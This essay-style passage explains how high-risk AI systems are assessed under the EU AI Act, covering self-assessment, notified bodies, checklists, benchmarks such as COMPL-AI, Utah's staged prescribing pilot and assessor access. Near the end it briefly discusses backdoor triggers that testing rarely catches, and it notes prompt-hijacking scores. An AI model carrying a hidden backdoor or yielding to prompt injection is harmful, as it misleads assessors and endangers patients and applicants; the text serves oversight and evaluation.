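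A provider that assesses its own system has to check that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, that the technical file shows compliance with the design requirements (including Article 15), and that the development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, without having to show the test results to anyone outside the company before the sale.

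A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical file. It can see the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It can also request access to the trained model, but only if necessary and after other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

The delay in standards matters more because of the rule for biometric systems. If no cited standards or common specifications cover Article 15 by December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body. A provider of recruitment software can assess its own product whether or not standards exist.

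An assessor can verify a system or validate it. *prEN 18286* (2025), CEN/CLC JTC 21's draft quality-management standard, defines *verification* as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets specified requirements. *Validation* also requires those requirements to be adequate for the intended purpose. If the only requirement is "at least 90% accurate", a system that always answers "benign" can meet it when at least 90% of cases are benign, so the requirement should fail validation.

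A provider also decides at the outset whether its system is high-risk. If it wrongly decides that the system isn't, it skips the conformity assessment. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), eleven practitioners tried a tool for sorting systems into the Act's risk categories. Of the ten who answered a follow-up survey, only five felt confident using the tool without support. The researchers had been in the room to explain unclear questions, so people working alone could be even less confident.

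Many smaller companies turn to free online compliance checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 of them and tested eight on six invented AI systems, producing 48 reports. The checkers covered risk categories fairly consistently but were weaker on robustness and cybersecurity. Their advice often repeated the legal duty without giving a concrete next step. Tao and colleagues consider the checkers useful only for early orientation and warn of "a false sense of compliance".

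### After the sale

A provider must monitor a high-risk system for as long as it is in use, following a plan in the technical file. Deployers must monitor the system's performance and tell the provider about serious incidents. The provider then has up to 15 days to report such an incident to the authorities, or 10 if someone has died. Providers of medical devices, such as the skin-cancer system, make most of these reports under medical-device law instead.

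Incident reports cover only the failures that someone notices. In the earlier example of the new camera, only three of the 21 missed melanomas were soon discovered, so an authority that relied on reports would at first learn of one failure in seven. Recruitment systems are even harder to monitor, because a rejected applicant rarely finds out whether a better system would have shortlisted them.

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. The draft quality-management standard, following the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The skin-cancer company can therefore avoid repeating the whole assessment if it describes its updates in advance, for example by stating that it will retrain the model every quarter and listing the tests each new version must pass.

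### Turning Article 15 into checks

Article 15 is worded broadly, so someone has to decide what to look for before testing a system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the Act's high-risk requirements into 11 categories, with 48 narrower requirements and 66 checks. Seven of the categories are the expert group's 2019 requirements, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

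Each check is either a *control*, which concerns procedures and documents, or a *test*, which concerns the system's behaviour. Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests. Five of those come under technical robustness and safety, which makes it the part of the framework that relies most on testing.

Buscemi and colleagues applied the framework to a system under development at Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The system monitors a vehicle's internal network for signs of a cyberattack. The table shows the seven robustness checks and the findings or recommendations from each.

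| Check | What the assessor looks for | Scania's system |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Tests under extreme loads or with unusual cases | Tests of early models with heavy simulated traffic |
| Drift detection | Monitoring for changes in the data | Advice to watch for changes, for example after firmware updates |
| Chaos engineering | Deliberate faults in a realistic environment | No entry |
| Fail-over architecture | Spare components that keep the system working | Advice to switch to simple rules or human monitoring |
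| Red-teaming | Deliberate attacks by testers | Tests with artificial attacks, including manipulated timing messages |
| Human fallback | A way to hand control to a person | A person verifies low-confidence detections |
| Calibration review | Agreement between confidence scores and performance | Confidence intervals and adjustable thresholds |

The framework has been tried on only one real system, mainly as a demonstration. Buscemi and colleagues don't report how many attacks Scania's system detected, or whether the checks found a fault that its engineers had missed. Some entries describe completed tests, while others give advice for later.

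The calibration entry looks complete but isn't, because neither confidence intervals nor adjustable thresholds show whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Calibration review is the framework's only robustness check on accuracy, although a separate documentation check covers performance metrics. A well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell melanomas from benign moles, so an assessor has to add a measure such as recall. The assessor also has to set a pass mark, which the framework deliberately leaves open.

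### 488 questions for a recruitment tool

A more detailed questionnaire can cover a particular use. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, from November 2026, breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Researchers at Italian universities developed the questionnaire with software and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

The example is a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, compare them with a job description and rank the applicants for a recruiter, who makes the final decision. One question under Article 15 concerns events at the model's supplier that could cause errors, such as an update that changes how the model scores applicants. The suggested evidence includes version control, a fallback mechanism and monitoring for unusual outputs. Asking about specific events and evidence is more useful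 than asking whether the system is robust, because an assessor can request the monitoring records and check what happened after the last update.

The provider of the recruitment system also can't answer some of the questions, because the supplier of a general-purpose model only has to give companies that build on it fairly general information about the model and its data. The supplier gives the authorities a fuller account of the training process and the reasons for design choices. The provider remains legally responsible for the recruitment system's conformity, even if it can't find out how the most important component was made.

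A contract with the supplier could fill part of this gap, and the Act calls for written agreements on information and technical access. But a small software company has little bargaining power against a major AI developer. The EU's AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, hadn't yet published its voluntary template terms for such agreements when the study appeared.

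The study probably overstates the problem for testing. It lists reports on *regressions*, cases where an update makes performance worse, as evidence available for open models. But a provider can also find regressions in a closed model by running the old and new versions on the same CVs. The supplier's secrecy does prevent the provider from finding the cause, or knowing whether the model saw some of the test material during training.

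The questionnaire has not yet been properly tested. The study presents a simplified example with one question per article and leaves user testing for later. The time required may be an obstacle, since at 20 minutes a question, the full set would take one person about four working weeks. That is reasonable for a system that ranks 100,000 applicants, but hard for a small company with several products.

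### Instruments that produce results

Some instruments run the tests themselves. Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022, and companies can run it on their own computers. It combines questions about 11 principles with software that tests fairness, explainability and robustness, for instance by measuring how much accuracy an image classifier loses when the pictures are blurred. It produces a report without a pass mark. In a separate pilot in 2025, Singapore paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers found that suitable test data rarely existed in advance, so they had to create it for each application.

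COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published in 2024, links the Act's principles to existing benchmarks for language models and gives each model scores between 0 and 1. Reuters reported that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average of the models tested, 0.89, and that Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 on resisting prompt hijacking, a form of prompt injection. Newer models have since replaced both.

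These scores make it possible to compare models, which a questionnaire can't do. But the Act's high-risk requirements apply to systems with an intended purpose. A recruitment company could choose the model with the best score and still build a system that misreads CVs with two columns. The Act also doesn't specify whether a score of 0.89 is enough.

Aviation relies more on independent checks during development than on a final score. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash. For 30 of them, someone other than the item's developer must do the checking, though this can be a colleague at the same company.

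Medical-device regulators review evidence before a device is sold and can order or request recalls afterwards. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Monitoring after the sale caught problems that the earlier review had missed. More devices could be faulty, since a recall requires someone to notice the fault.

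### Staged oversight in Utah

An authority can also introduce a system gradually and reduce supervision as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that Utah had allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

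A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without an error would put the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and 500 would put it below about 0.6%. The first stage is therefore good at catching a system that fails often, but not one that fails occasionally. A system with an error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100 patients.

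The move to the second stage matters more than it appears from the numbers, because errors can now reach patients before anyone sees them. If the true error rate were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a drug that can stop the heart, so the short list of treatments protects patients as much as the physicians' reviews do.

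The bounds also hold only if the physicians recognise every error. If they overlook half, the bound rises to about 6% for 100 patients with no recorded errors and about 1.2% for 500. The state could measure how many errors they overlook by having a second physician assess some patients without seeing the AI's proposal.

How well the final stage works depends on the sample size. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 at random. On average, the sample will include one in ten errors. If an update raised the error rate to 3%, the sample would have a 46% chance of including at least one error in the first week and an 84% chance within three weeks. After three weeks, about 18 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

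Pooling all 500 patients can also hide a weakness in a small group. If 25 of them have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, zero errors among those 25 would still be compatible with an error rate of 11% for that group. The state could keep the stricter review for each group until that group has enough patients.

### Box-ticking

Critics of self-assessment argue that a company under pressure to sell will look for the answer that lets it continue. The Assessment List makes this easy because many of its questions can be answered with a plain "yes". PANELFIT went further by turning the 2019 version into statements with boxes to tick. One statement includes the claim that the organisation "verified how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments", which no finite set of tests could fully establish.

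There is some evidence that developers often don't fix the problems they find. In *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), a study of 34 practitioners, half said they had not fixed trustworthiness problems they discovered in their projects. Another 35% had dealt with the problem themselves, and 15% had turned to someone else. The study covered privacy, fairness and other principles together, so the figures could differ for robustness.

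The Act's structure may encourage paperwork. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, of which 31% directly address risks specific to AI, 46% concern processes, and 23% concern documents. Article 15 is an exception, with six of its eight requirements addressing AI risks. The four people who classified the requirements all worked at the same institution, and they agreed least about which ones addressed AI risks.

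Requiring documentation can support testing. A signed and dated test report gives an authority something to check, and an engineer who has to sign it has a reason to be careful. The duty to run a risk-management process can also lead a provider to test for dangers that legislators did not foresee. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the Act deliberately leaves providers to identify specific risks.

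Better questions also make box-ticking harder. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* argues that designers should justify choosing one safeguard over another instead of answering yes or no. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists documents that could support each answer, such as red-team reports, stress-test results and written procedures for switching to a fallback.

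Outside assessment, the usual alternative, can also become a box-ticking exercise if the assessor reads only what the manufacturer provides. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone until regulators discovered it in 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but never examined its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

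The EU's legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because existing certifiers know product safety, while recruitment and credit systems pose different risks. This is a good reason to phase in outside checks, but a weak one for leaving self-assessments unexamined. Each year, authorities could choose a few providers at random and rerun their tests on data the providers haven't seen. The Epic sepsis model's AUROC was far lower in an outside test than in the company's information sheet, which suggests that these checks would be worth the cost.

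### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. A benchmark called "robustness" might measure only how well a model handles typing errors in English. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Many also aimed to measure a broad ability, such as reasoning, without defining it clearly.

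Scores can also be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 70% of unseen questions of a certain kind but has memorised the answers to 20% of the test questions. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. If the pass mark is 75%, it passes only because of what it memorised.

Researchers can check whether a model has memorised test answers by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a well-known test of school mathematics, and some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions. The leading models showed little or no drop. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain every good result, but a buyer can't tell from the original score alone which models have benefited from it.

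Even an imperfect benchmark is arguably better than a company's opinion of its own product. Anyone can repeat a benchmark test, and researchers can correct mistakes once they find them, as they did with the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench. A low score is often informative even when a high one isn't. For example, a model that fails to resist simple prompt injection in a benchmark is unlikely to resist a determined attacker in a hospital.

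A benchmark is most useful early, for ruling out unsuitable models. To show that a finished system is good enough, a provider needs cases from its intended use. For a recruitment system, these might be real CVs that experienced recruiters have ranked independently. Those rankings would have their own flaws, including the recruiters' prejudices, so the provider would also have to justify its choice of recruiters.

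### What assessors can see

An assessor who sees only selected information may reach a conclusion that the full evidence wouldn't support. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about its flight-control software from the regulator. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it had much more access to internal material than most outside assessors of AI get, but its review was still fairly light.

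For high-risk systems in the EU, the powers of a notified body partly answer this objection, but they apply to the provider seeking the certificate. If the recruitment company rents a language model over the internet, it has no copy of the model to hand over. The assessor would need the supplier's cooperation, and the supplier may refuse to protect trade secrets.

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access to their models. Someone who steals a model can search it for weaknesses at leisure and share them with others. This risk justifies controlling how assessors work, for example by having them inspect the model on the company's premises, but not excluding them.

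How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim. To measure the recall of the skin-cancer system, the assessor needs only to choose the photographs independently, submit them and compare the system's answers with the biopsy results. This doesn't require any knowledge of the neural network.

A claim that the model contains no backdoor is hard to check by testing alone. If the trigger is a pattern that occurs by chance in one photograph in a million, a test with 3,000 photographs has about a 0.3% chance of including it. An assessor who can examine the training data and the model has a better chance of finding signs of tampering, but may still miss them. A certificate should therefore state what the assessor had access to, so that a hospital can see which of the provider's claims the assessor could check.
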